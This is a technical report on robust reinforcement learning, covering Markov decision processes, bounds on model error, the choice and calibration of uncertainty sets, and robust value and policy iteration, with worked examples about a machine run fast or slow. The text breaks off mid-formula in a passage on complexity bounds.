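# Robust reinforcement learning for a single agent under uncertain transitions and rewards

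## Markov decision processes and the effect of a wrong model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns a high total of numerical rewards. Much of this learning takes place in a model of the world, which may be a simulator or a table of probabilities estimated from past data. The agent must then act in the real world, where the probabilities and rewards are somewhat different. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose behaviour that performs well despite these differences. This report covers the case of a single agent.

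### The parts of a Markov decision process

Nearly all of the theory is based on the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates it to the late 1940s and 1950s, when researchers used it for problems such as managing an inventory over time. An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

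Rewards may continue forever, so the agent needs a way to add them up. Usually, each reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$ is the discount factor, and the sum is called the discounted return. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process stops at any given step, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has observed so far. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The highest value that any policy can reach, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

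$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, under the action that maximises this sum. The equation has exactly one solution. Value iteration finds it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, which multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$ each time. A policy that picks a maximising action in every state under this solution is optimal, even among history-dependent policies. These results assume that $P$ and $r$ are correct.

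A small error in a transition probability can cause a large error in the value. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step until it fails for good, and it fails after each step with probability $p$. Its value satisfies $V=1+\gamma(1-p)V$, so $V=1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the value is 50.3 when $p=0.01$ and 33.6 when $p=0.02$, so raising the failure probability by one percentage point reduces the value by about a third.

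The error can also change the decision. Suppose the operator can instead run the machine slowly, for a reward of 0.7 per step and a known failure probability of 0.005. Slow running is worth 46.8. An operator who believes that fast running fails with probability 0.01 will value it at 50.3 and choose it. If the true probability is 0.02, fast running is worth only 33.6, about 13 less than slow running.

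### How far a wrong model can move the value

The general result here is the simulation lemma, which bounds the difference between a policy's value in one model and its value in another. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give both the standard version and a sharper one. Take rewards between 0 and 1. Let the two models disagree about any expected reward by at most $\epsilon_R$, and about the next-state distribution by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities). Then, for every policy and every starting state,

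$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In a single step, the wrong model's reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$. The model also assigns a share $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong states, and since every state is worth between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, this changes the value by at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Any gap in value at the next state is multiplied by $\gamma$. The largest gap $G$ therefore satisfies $G\le\epsilon_R+\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)+\gamma G$, and solving for $G$ gives the bound.

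What matters most is the square in the second term. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same moral from it: errors in the transition probabilities scale with the square of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, and reward errors are mild by comparison. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can move the value by at most 1. For a transition error of 0.01 the bound is 99, on a scale that only runs to 100. (Where rewards can go up to some other maximum $R_{\max}$, the transition term grows by that factor, as in the version that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses.)

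A bound of 99 out of 100 is nearly useless, and Lobel and Parr explain why it comes out so large. The recursion misplaces a fresh share $\delta$ of the probability at every step, and carries on after it has misplaced more than all there is. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that both models assign to the same states. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of it, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains. Adding up over time gives

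$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

For a transition error of 0.01, the bound is 49.7. No smaller bound holds in general, because the values of a machine that never fails and one that fails with probability $\delta$ differ by exactly this bound. Raising the failure probability from 0 to 0.01 lowers the value from 100 to 50.3, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the value by only another 16.7. Even a tight general bound can therefore overstate the loss in a particular problem by a factor of three, which is a good reason to compute the worst case for the problem at hand.

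Both bounds compare the value of one policy in two models. If a policy is optimal in the wrong model, its loss in the true model is at most twice the corresponding bound. This is because the model error may lower the estimated value of the truly best policy by up to the full bound and raise that of the chosen policy by as much.

### Why the chosen policy looks better than it is

The second of those errors is more insidious because optimisation selects for it. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, give a very simple example with one state and two actions, both with noisy rewards that average zero. The planner tries each action $n$ times and keeps the one with the higher average. Each average is an unbiased estimate of zero, but the larger of the two is positive in expectation. With noise of standard deviation 1 and $n = 100$,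 its expected value is about 0.056 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the planner therefore overestimates the return by about 5.6 on average.

Before measuring the effect on real data, they separate two kinds of variance. Internal variance is the randomness inside a known model. A machine with a failure probability of exactly 0.01 may break on its first step or run for 300, and the value function already averages over this randomness. Parametric variance comes from having estimated the model. Someone who owns a thousand machines can largely ignore internal variance because it averages out across them, but an error in the estimate of $p$ affects all thousand at once. Robustness in this report means robustness to errors in the model, so even a fully robust agent can get low returns by chance.

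The data came from the women's clothing division of a mail-order firm and covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations, each for one customer over one mailing period. A customer's state was one of 64 cells, defined by how recently she had bought, how many items, and at what average price. The action was to mail her a catalogue or not. Mannor and colleagues treated the model fitted to all of the data as the truth and examined what a firm with only a fraction of the data would have concluded.

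The true value of the mailing policy the firm had followed was 28.54 dollars per customer, averaged equally over the states, at a discount factor of 0.98. The customers were divided into 250 samples of about 657,000 observations each, and the value was estimated from every sample. The estimates averaged 28.65 dollars, so they had almost no bias, but their standard deviation was 0.97 dollars and their 95% range ran from 26.59 to 30.49. The transition probabilities behind these estimates were off by only about 0.0006 on average.

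They then used 1% of the data to compute the best policy for the estimated model, and valued that policy on both the same sample and the held-out data. The value from the original sample was too high by an average of 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59, or roughly $2.10. This overestimate was about two fifths of $5.05, the amount by which the best possible policy beats the historical one. With 20% of the data, the overestimate fell to 1.6%, and the chosen policy's true value was about 0.9% below the optimum.

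These numbers are moderate, and they did not grow with the discount factor as the worst-case bound might suggest. With 20% of the data, the overstatement stayed between 0.4% and 1.8% across discount factors from 0.5 to 0.996. But even 1% of this data set is 1.6 million observations for 64 states and two actions, and few planners have that many.

Estimating the policy's value on held-out data removes the overstatement if the estimation errors in the two samples are independent. The policy itself still suits the errors in the first sample, and Mannor and colleagues doubt that any general procedure could fix that. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, connect the effect to the optimizer's curse in decision theory, the disappointment that follows on average from picking the option with the best estimate. They add that in a sequential problem the skewed belief persists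 throughout the planning period.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The catalogue experiment isolates one cause of a wrong model, too little data, because the model it treated as the truth had the same 64 states and was fitted to a larger sample from the same customers in the same years. A shortage of data is the easiest cause to deal with, since the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, and statistical methods can be used to estimate how large the remaining error is likely to be.

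Errors in the simulator itself are harder to deal with than sampling error. If its equations leave out friction, or if its states lump together customers who behave differently, running more simulated steps only produces more precise estimates of the wrong probabilities. Confidence intervals computed inside the simulator do not measure this error, so someone has to judge its size from knowledge of the system or measurements on the real one.

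The environment may also change after the data are collected. Estimates from mailings between 1996 and 2002 could be exact for those years but wrong for 2003. More data then helps only if it is recent. The designer must also decide whether to assume that the probabilities can keep changing while the agent acts, because changing probabilities pose a different mathematical problem from a model that is unknown but fixed.

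In practice, the causes of model error occur together, but distinguishing them is still useful because a set of models based only on sampling error does not protect against the others.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

The robust approach replaces the single best estimate, the nominal model, with a set $\mathcal U$ of models that the designer wants protection against. This is the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément motivates it with the confidence intervals that one can draw around estimated transition probabilities. The aim is then to find the policy with the highest return in its own worst model:

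$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E^{\pi}_{P,r}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy $\pi$. The minimisation is often pictured as the move of an opponent, nature, which sees the policy and picks the model in the set that gives it the lowest value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a game of this kind between agent and nature. Nature is a device for calculating the worst case, and using it does not require believing that the world is hostile. In the basic version, nature chooses one model at the start and keeps to it.

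In the machine example, suppose the failure probability under fast running can lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.02. The worst case is 0.02, which gives fast running a robust value of 33.6. Slow running has a value of 46.8, so the robust operator runs the machine slowly. Compared with fast running, this choice lowers the value by 3.4 if the nominal probability of 0.01 is correct and raises it by about 13 if the true probability is 0.02. If the upper end of the range were below about 0.0115, fast running would be better even in the worst case.

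If the true model lies in the uncertainty set, the policy's expected return is at least the robust value. The catalogue planner's estimate, by contrast, was too high on average. The guarantee no longer holds if the true model lies outside the set, but a set wide enough to rule that out may produce a policy too cautious to be of much use.

The objective is also much harder to optimise than the ordinary one. For an arbitrary uncertainty set, the optimal policy may not be stationary. Efficient methods depend on a condition called rectangularity, which allows the uncertain transitions and rewards to vary independently from state to state.

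Ou and Bi trace the idea to Satia and Lave (1973). It was known for some decades as MDPs with imprecisely known parameters, and their review includes White and Eldeib (1994) and Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) in this line of work. Givan, Leach and Dean studied bounded-parameter MDPs, in which each probability has a lower and an upper limit. Suilen and colleagues consider that model one of the field's origins, along with the interval Markov chains used in formal verification. Most of this early work described the uncertainty with linear constraints on the probabilities and solved linear programs at each iteration. Ou and Bi criticize this approach because it required heavy computation and because the sets could represent statistical uncertainty so poorly that the resulting policies were far too cautious.

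Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) independently gave the subject its modern form. They built uncertainty sets from statistical quantities, such as the likelihood of the observed data or a distance from the estimated distribution. Assuming rectangularity, they extended value iteration to the worst case by minimising over the uncertainty set within each update.

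## Choosing the distance and size of the uncertainty set

Most designers build the uncertainty set one state-action pair at a time. For each pair, they include every distribution $p$ over next states whose distance from the nominal distribution $\hat p$ is at most a chosen radius. The full set contains every combination of these distributions, so the next-state probabilities of each pair can vary independently of the others. This property is called (s,a)-rectangularity. The type of distance determines which errors the set can represent, and the radius limits their size.

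To compare the distances, suppose an operator has watched a machine for 100 steps under one action. It ran normally after 90 of them, developed a minor fault after 10, and never broke down, so the nominal probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the three next states are worth 50, 40 and 0, the expected next value is 49.

### The common sets

| Set | Distributions it contains | Transitions with nominal probability zero |
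|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $l_i \le p_i \le u_i$ for each next state $i$ | Possible wherever $u_i > 0$ |
| Total variation (or L1) ball | $\tfrac12\sum_i \lvert p_i-\hat p_i\rvert \le \rho$ | Possible |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/\hat p_i) \le \rho$ | Impossible |
| Chi-square ball | $\sum_i (p_i-\hat p_i)^2/\hat p_i \le \rho$ | Impossible |
| Wasserstein ball | $W(p,\hat p)\le\rho$ | Possible, and cheap for nearby states |
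| Contamination | $p=(1-\rho)\hat p+\rho q$ for any distribution $q$ | Possible |

Intervals suit cases where the designer knows bounds on individual probabilities, such as a published upper limit on a failure rate. They can also come from data. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) computes an exact binomial confidence interval for each next state, and allows every distribution where there are no observations. With such an interval at 95% confidence, a breakdown that never occurred in 100 steps may still have a probability of up to 3.6%. The worst case in the example is then 46.8.

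A total variation ball limits how much probability the nominal model may have misplaced, but not which next states are affected. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so the equivalent L1 radius is also twice as large. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst case in the example moves a tenth of the probability from the best state to the worst, and the expected next value falls to 44. Designers sometimes exclude new transitions by hand. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) keeps only the next states that the nominal model already allows, which would raise the worst case in the example to 48. This is safe if the list of possible next states comes from knowledge of the system, but risky if it comes from the data, because a breakdown with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 steps.

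The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily we could distinguish two distributions using data. It is infinite if $p$ gives some probability to a state where $\hat p$ gives none, so a KL ball only represents errors in how often known outcomes occur. With a radius of 0.044, nature can double the probability of a minor fault to 0.2, which gives a worst case of 48, but it cannot cause a breakdown.

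The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) studies the divergence with the observed frequencies first and the true distribution second. A ball defined that way contains the distributions under which the observed data are reasonably likely, including some that allow unseen transitions. At the same radius of 0.044, a breakdown could have a probability of about 4%.

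The chi-square ball also confines nature to known outcomes, and it makes large changes to rare ones especially expensive. For a small radius, its worst case has a simple form:

$$\min_p \sum_i p_iV_i=\sum_i\hat p_iV_i-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V)}.$$

The penalty therefore applies to actions whose outcomes already vary under the nominal model. In the example, the variance is 9, and a radius of 0.11 again gives about 48. If an action is deterministic under the nominal model, neither this ball nor the KL ball in the table adds any uncertainty, whatever the radius. This is a serious weakness when the nominal model is a simulator that leaves out randomness.

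The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart states are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a simulator predicts that a robot arm will stop at 1.00 metres, and it actually stops at 1.01. The total variation distance between the two outcomes is at its maximum of 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. It is therefore the natural choice for sensor offsets or small errors in friction. If the value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, the worst case loses at most $L\rho$. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses balls of this kind, with one common radius for all state-action pairs. The designer must supply a meaningful distance between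 states, which is easy for positions but much harder for, say, categories of customer.

A contamination set models occasional gross failure. The nominal model applies with probability $1-\rho$, and otherwise anything may happen. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the resulting worst-case value, $1-\rho$ times the nominal expected value plus $\rho$ times the lowest value of any state. In the example, $\rho = 0.1$ gives 44.1. The lowest-valued state may be physically unreachable from the current state, so the set can be very pessimistic in large problems.

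The distance also affects how quickly a computer can find the worst case and how much data a learner needs. But a set that cannot represent the likely error gives no protection against it.

### Setting the radius from data

For the L1 ball, a standard concentration bound gives the radius directly. Take $n$ independent observations of the next state after one state-action pair, with $k$ possible next states. As Mardia and colleagues restate it, the bound implies

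$$\Pr\big(\lVert\hat p-p\rVert_1\ge\epsilon\big)\le(2^k-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

The L1 distance is twice the largest error that $\hat p$ makes about the probability of any group of next states. There are $2^k-2$ groups, leaving out the empty one and the one that contains everything. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large error for each group by the exponential term, and adding up these chances gives the result. Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted failure probability $\delta$ gives the radius:

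$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^k-2}{\delta}}.$$

With 5 possible next states and 95% confidence, the L1 radius is 0.36 after 100 observations and 0.11 after 1,000. In total variation, the radii are 0.18 and 0.06.

This covers only one state-action pair. A guarantee for the whole policy requires all the sets to be valid at once, and the simplest way to ensure that is to divide $\delta$ by the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, the radius rises from 0.36 to 0.47 after 100 observations of each, and from 0.11 to 0.15 after 1,000. The radius depends on the number of pairs only through a logarithm, so even with a million pairs it would rise only to 0.64 after 100 observations of each.

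The number of possible next states has a larger effect on how much data is needed. Russel and Petrik (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, note that the term $2^k$ makes the radius grow with the square root of the number of states when every state is a possible successor. To keep the radius constant, the number of observations per state-action pair must grow in proportion to the number of states. Since the number of pairs also grows with the number of states, the total data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

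### What the guarantee covers

With the radius above, the uncertainty set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sampling of the data. When it does, every policy's robust value is a lower bound on its value under the true model.

A lower bound on the return can be correct but too loose to be useful. Russel and Petrik note that the smallest reward divided by $1-\gamma$ is also a safe estimate, and it can be computed without data. Suppose the earlier machine, which earns 1 per step until it fails, has not failed in 100 observed steps. Its nominal value at a discount factor of 0.99 is 100. The L1 bound with two next states allows a failure probability of up to 0.136, which reduces the robust value to 6.9. If leaving the machine off earned a guaranteed 0.1 per step, worth 10 in total, the robust choice would be never to turn it on.

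Much of this pessimism comes from the bound. Frequencies near zero vary less than frequencies near one half, which the simple L1 formula ignores. An exact one-sided binomial limit at the same confidence allows a failure probability of only 3.0%, and the robust value becomes 25.5. After 1,000 steps without failure the two methods give 19 and 77. (The full version of the bound in Mardia and colleagues contains a factor for this effect, but the factor depends on the unknown true distribution.)

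The guarantee concerns only the expected return, and it does not cover the errors of a simulator that supplied the observations.

### Why confidence regions are larger than necessary

The robust value can be a correct lower bound even when the true model lies outside the set. For a given value function $V$, the worst expected next value in the set only has to be no higher than the expected next value under the true model. A confidence region ensures this for every possible value function at once, but it only has to hold for the one the planner ends up using.

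*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a single step and three outcomes, whose rewards are 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The uncertainty is described by a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over models that combines prior beliefs with the data. On average, the posterior gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The L1 ball that contains 80% of the posterior has a radius of 0.277, which lets the probability of the bad outcome rise from 0.04 to 0.18. The worst-case reward is then 0.025. Yet by the paper's calculation, the posterior gives an 80% probability that the expected reward is at least 0.17 (the exact formula for this distribution gives 0.15). The radius has to be this large because the split between the first two outcomes is so uncertain. That split doesn't affect the reward, but in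 the worst case the whole radius goes to raising the probability of the third outcome.

Russel and Petrik designed a method to avoid this waste. They start from a plain Bayesian set, built by drawing 1,000 models from the posterior, measuring each one's distance from the mean, and choosing the smallest radius that leaves out at most a share $\delta$ divided by the number of state-action pairs. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) extends this to distances that weight some next states more than others. Dividing by the number of pairs is again a weak point, and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) calls it impractical for large problems. With 100 pairs and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is the 99.95th percentile of the distances, which 1,000 samples cannot estimate well.

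Their improved method, called RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), shapes the set around the value function:

1. Guess a value function, for example the optimal one for the mean model.
2. For each state-action pair, use the posterior samples to find a low percentile of the expected next value under this function.
3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains at least one distribution at or below this percentile. Its centre may move away from the mean.
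4. Solve the robust problem with these sets, which produces a new value function.
5. If the sets are not safe for the new function, add it to the list and rebuild each ball so that it is safe for every function on the list.

When the list contains only one function, each ball shrinks to a single, deliberately pessimistic distribution. The procedure may never finish, so the implementation goes back to the plain Bayesian sets if it is still running after 100 rounds.

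Russel and Petrik ran a test with one state-action pair and five next states worth 1 to 5, with a target error rate of 5% for the bounds. The preprint of the same paper reports that the bounds from Hoeffding's inequality and from the plain Bayesian sets were never wrong in 200 simulated data sets, while the RSVF bounds had an error rate of 5%. In their earlier workshop paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), they used a full problem about controlling an invasive species. The RSVF bounds there were tighter than the plain Bayesian ones by almost a factor of two, but none of the robust methods produced a wrong bound, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary. The workshop paper attributes this partly to the division of $\delta$ among the state-action pairs and partly to rectangularity itself.

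These gains are in the quality of the bound. The experiments compare each method's guaranteed return with the best return possible in the true model, but do not show that the RSVF policy achieves a higher return in use. RSVF also needs a prior, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that prior. It cannot give a bound that holds for 95% of data sets whatever the true model is, because the value function would then vary with the data and could not be treated as fixed.

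### Calibrating the radius on held-out data

Concentration bounds and posteriors are hard to use when the model is a neural network. Several papers from 2026 instead set the radius with conformal prediction, which uses the model's errors on data held out from training. The method measures the distance between prediction and outcome on each held-out example and takes a high quantile of these distances as the radius. With 100 examples and a target coverage of 95%, the radius is the 96th smallest distance. This requires no assumption about the form of the distribution, but future errors must be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

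*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets the radius of a KL ball in this way, for a learned model that predicts the future in a compressed form. In a sequential problem, if each step's set covers the truth with probability 0.95 and the steps are independent, the chance that the first 100 sets all cover it is 0.6%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore scores whole trajectories to choose its maximum radius. The method starts with this radius during use and adjusts it based on the model's observed prediction errors.

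Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail, because the held-out data usually come from an older policy. The new policy may visit states that the old one avoided, where the model's errors could be larger.

One can also calibrate the robust solution's performance guarantee instead of the uncertainty set. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this for single-stage decisions. It solves the robust problem for each candidate radius and counts how often the guarantee holds. If no radius reaches the target rate, it doubles the largest one and repeats the test. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) also aims for a stated coverage rate for the robust solution on new data. Calibrating the guarantee seems more sensible, for the same reason that RSVF is better than a confidence region, but applying this approach to sequential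 problems requires many complete trajectories instead of many single transitions.

### Choosing a radius without data

When there are no observations of the real system, the radius has to come from engineering knowledge. Suppose a robot's wheels slip with a nominal probability of 0.1, and the manufacturer's tolerance allows up to 0.2. If slipping leads to different next states from not slipping, the nominal and worst-case distributions are 0.1 apart in total variation, so 0.1 is the smallest radius that covers the tolerance. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* follows this logic in its model-mismatch experiments, where the planner's slip probability differs from the environment's and the radius is large enough to include the true one. A real designer does not know the true probability and has to use the tolerance instead.

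When several parameters are uncertain, one can run the simulator at each tolerance limit and at combinations of these limits, and measure how far the next-state distribution moves for every state-action pair. The largest distance for each pair is its radius. This radius will usually be too large, because a ball large enough to include extra slipping also contains many changes unrelated to slipping. If only one or two parameters matter, an interval for each parameter describes the error better. However, the same slip probability then applies in every state, so the set is no longer rectangular.

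As another check, a team with several simulators, built on different physics engines or by different people, can plan with one and measure its distance from the held-out others. If the real system were another draw from the same source as 19 held-out simulators, the chance that it would lie further away than all of them would be at most 1 in 20. This bound is optimistic because simulators tend to leave out the same things, so the resulting radius is best treated as a minimum.

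### Signs of a radius that is too large or too small

A radius that is too large first affects the values, which fall towards the smallest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, and the differences between actions almost disappear. The policy then chooses whatever action avoids the uncertain transitions. Another sign is that the return on held-out data never falls below the guaranteed return, when the target was for this to happen 5% of the time. The worst-case model, which the calculation already produces, is also worth inspecting. If an engineer who knows the system can immediately rule it out, the set is too large or has the wrong shape.

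A radius that is too small is harder to notice because the results look good. The robust policy is the same as the nominal one, and its robust value is only slightly lower than its nominal value. This may be correct if one action is clearly best, but it may also mean that the set leaves out the errors that matter. The clearest evidence that the radius is too small is a return on held-out data, averaged over enough runs, that falls below the robust value more often than $\delta$ permits. A single observed transition that has zero probability under every model in the set proves the set wrong, and increasing the radius of a KL or chi-square ball will not fix it.

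Solving the problem for a range of radii is an easy way to check for both errors. In the earlier choice between fast and slow running, the robust decision changed when the upper limit on the failure probability passed about 0.0115. A designer who is sure that the limit is well above or below this threshold does not need to know the limit precisely. If the plausible range includes the threshold, more data on that one transition will help more than calculating the radius more precisely everywhere else.

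## Computing a worst-case optimal policy

Once the designer has fixed the uncertainty set, the remaining task is to find the policy with the highest robust value. Trying every policy is hopeless, since 20 states with two actions each already allow about a million deterministic stationary policies, each with its own worst model. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, however, nature's choices for different state-action pairs are independent, so the long-run problem splits into one-step problems. The optimal robust value then satisfies a Bellman equation with an extra minimisation:

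$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the robust Bellman operator. A policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal, and it can be deterministic and memoryless. The rewards here are known exactly. If each reward could lie anywhere in its own interval, we would replace it with the interval's lower limit.

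### Robust value iteration

The simplest algorithm applies this operator over and over:

1. Start from any guess $V$, such as zero in every state.
2. For each state-action pair, find the distribution in its uncertainty set with the lowest expected next value under $V$.
3. Discount that expected value and add the reward. This is the action's worst-case value.
4. Set the new $V(s)$ to the highest worst-case value among the actions in $s$.
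5. Repeat from step 2 until the values change very little.

A sweep is one pass over all the states. Sweeps converge because each one multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in an ordinary MDP. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state, their expected next values under a fixed model also differ by at most $d$, because an expectation is an average, and discounting shrinks the difference to at most $\gamma d$. Taking the minimum over models and the maximum over actions preserves this bound, because if every number in a collection moves by at most $\gamma d$, so do its minimum and maximum. Grand-Clément shows that this argument does not need rectangularity, but without rectangularity the limit may not be the robust value of any policy.

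### A machine that can run fast or slow

Suppose an operator can run a machine fast or slow, with a discount factor of 0.9. A broken machine stays broken and has a value of 0. Running the machine fast gives a reward of 10 per step, with a nominal failure probability of 0.10 that could be as high as 0.20. Running it slow gives a reward of 6, with a nominal failure probability of 0.02 that could be as high as 0.03.

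If the operator always makes the same choice, the value of a working machine is the reward divided by $1-0.9(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure probability.

| | Nominal value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 52.6 | 35.7 |
| Always slow | 50.9 | 47.2 |

Fast running is better by 1.8 under the nominal model, but slow running is better by 11.5 in the worst case. This reversal depends on how much better the operator knows the slow setting than the fast one. If both failure probabilities could rise by the same amount, fast running would remain better no matter how large that amount was.

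Robust value iteration finds this without comparing whole policies. A broken machine is worth less than a working one, so the minimisation always selects the highest failure probability. Each sweep computes $10+0.72V$ for running fast and $6+0.873V$ for running slowly, where $V$ is the current value of a working machine, and keeps the larger.

| Sweep | Fast | Slow | New value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
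| 1 | 10.000 | 6.000 | 10.000 | Fast |
| 2 | 17.200 | 14.730 | 17.200 | Fast |
| 3 | 22.384 | 21.016 | 22.384 | Fast |
| 4 | 26.116 | 25.541 | 26.116 | Fast |
| 5 | 28.804 | 28.800 | 28.804 | Fast |
| 6 | 30.739 | 31.146 | 31.146 | Slow |
| 7 | 32.425 | 33.190 | 33.190 | Slow |
| 20 | 42.033 | 44.840 | 44.840 | Slow |
| Limit | 44.016 | 47.244 | 47.244 | Slow |

If value iteration starts from zero, the value after $t$ sweeps is the best worst-case return over $t$ steps. An operator who plans to scrap the machine after five steps should run it fast throughout, because there is too little future income to protect. Slow running is better once the value of a working machine exceeds about 26.1. In the nominal model, the threshold is 55.6, which the value never reaches, so fast running is the better choice on every sweep of ordinary value iteration.

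### When to stop

The first five sweeps all give the same wrong action, so a policy that has stopped changing may still not be optimal. The size of the last change in the values is a reliable test. If a sweep changes no value by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, the values before the sweep were within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, because the error before the sweep is at most the largest change plus the error after it, and the error after it is at most $\gamma$ times the error before.

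For an accuracy of 0.1, the machine's value has to change by less than 0.01 in a sweep. This first happens in sweep 47, when the error is about 0.06. A general bound in Grand-Clément's notes gives at most 70 sweeps for this accuracy. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound rises to 922.

Even if the values are within $\epsilon$ of the optimal robust values, the policy that is best under them may lose up to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in robust value, which is 1.8 in this example. The actual loss here is zero because the choice has been right since the sixth sweep, but the operator could not have known that from the values at the time.

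### Robust policy iteration

Robust policy iteration computes the robust value of a whole policy before changing it:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the policy's robust value in every state.
3. In every state, choose the action with the highest worst-case value under this value function, keeping the old action if it ties for best.
4. Stop if no action has changed. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose the operator starts with fast running, which has a robust value of 35.7. Given this value, running slowly for one step is worth $6+0.873\times35.7=37.2$, so the algorithm switches the policy to slow running. The robust value of slow running is 47.2, and one fast step is now worth only 44.0, so the algorithm stops with the exact answer after two evaluations.

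Each policy evaluation takes much more computation than a sweep. In an ordinary MDP, it means solving a system of linear equations. In a robust MDP, it also requires finding the worst model, which depends on the value function, which in turn depends on the model. Grand-Clément treats this step as an MDP in which nature's actions are the models in the uncertainty set and the rewards are negated. One can solve it with value iteration or policy iteration over models.

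Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann compare the two approaches in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Both have the same guaranteed convergence rate, $\gamma$ per iteration, but policy iteration tends to be faster in practice when the discount factor is close to 1. The usual implementation of policy iteration solves a large linear program at every evaluation, which restricts it to small problems.

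For ordinary MDPs the standard remedy is to evaluate each policy only roughly, with a few sweeps. In a robust MDP, the algorithm alternates between maximising over actions and minimising over models, and errors from careless approximation can make it cycle forever. Ho and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Condon, which showed that several natural variants loop on some inputs. In 2013, Kaufman and Schaefer published a version with a convergence proof for (s,a)-rectangular sets. The 2021 method, partial policy iteration, also handles sets that link the actions in a state, and it can use faster methods than value iteration for the rough evaluations. It keeps the guaranteed convergence rate of $\gamma$.

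Several results from 2026 concern the exact number of operations. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, however many digits the input numbers have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves this for robust policy iteration at a fixed discount factor, with sets that limit the largest error in any single probability. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extend the result to general intervals, weighted L1 balls and Wasserstein balls. With $S$ states and $M$ state-action pairs, their bound is

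$$O\Big((M-S+1)\big[(1+G)(S^3+C_{\text{in}})+C_{\text{out}}\big]\Big).$$

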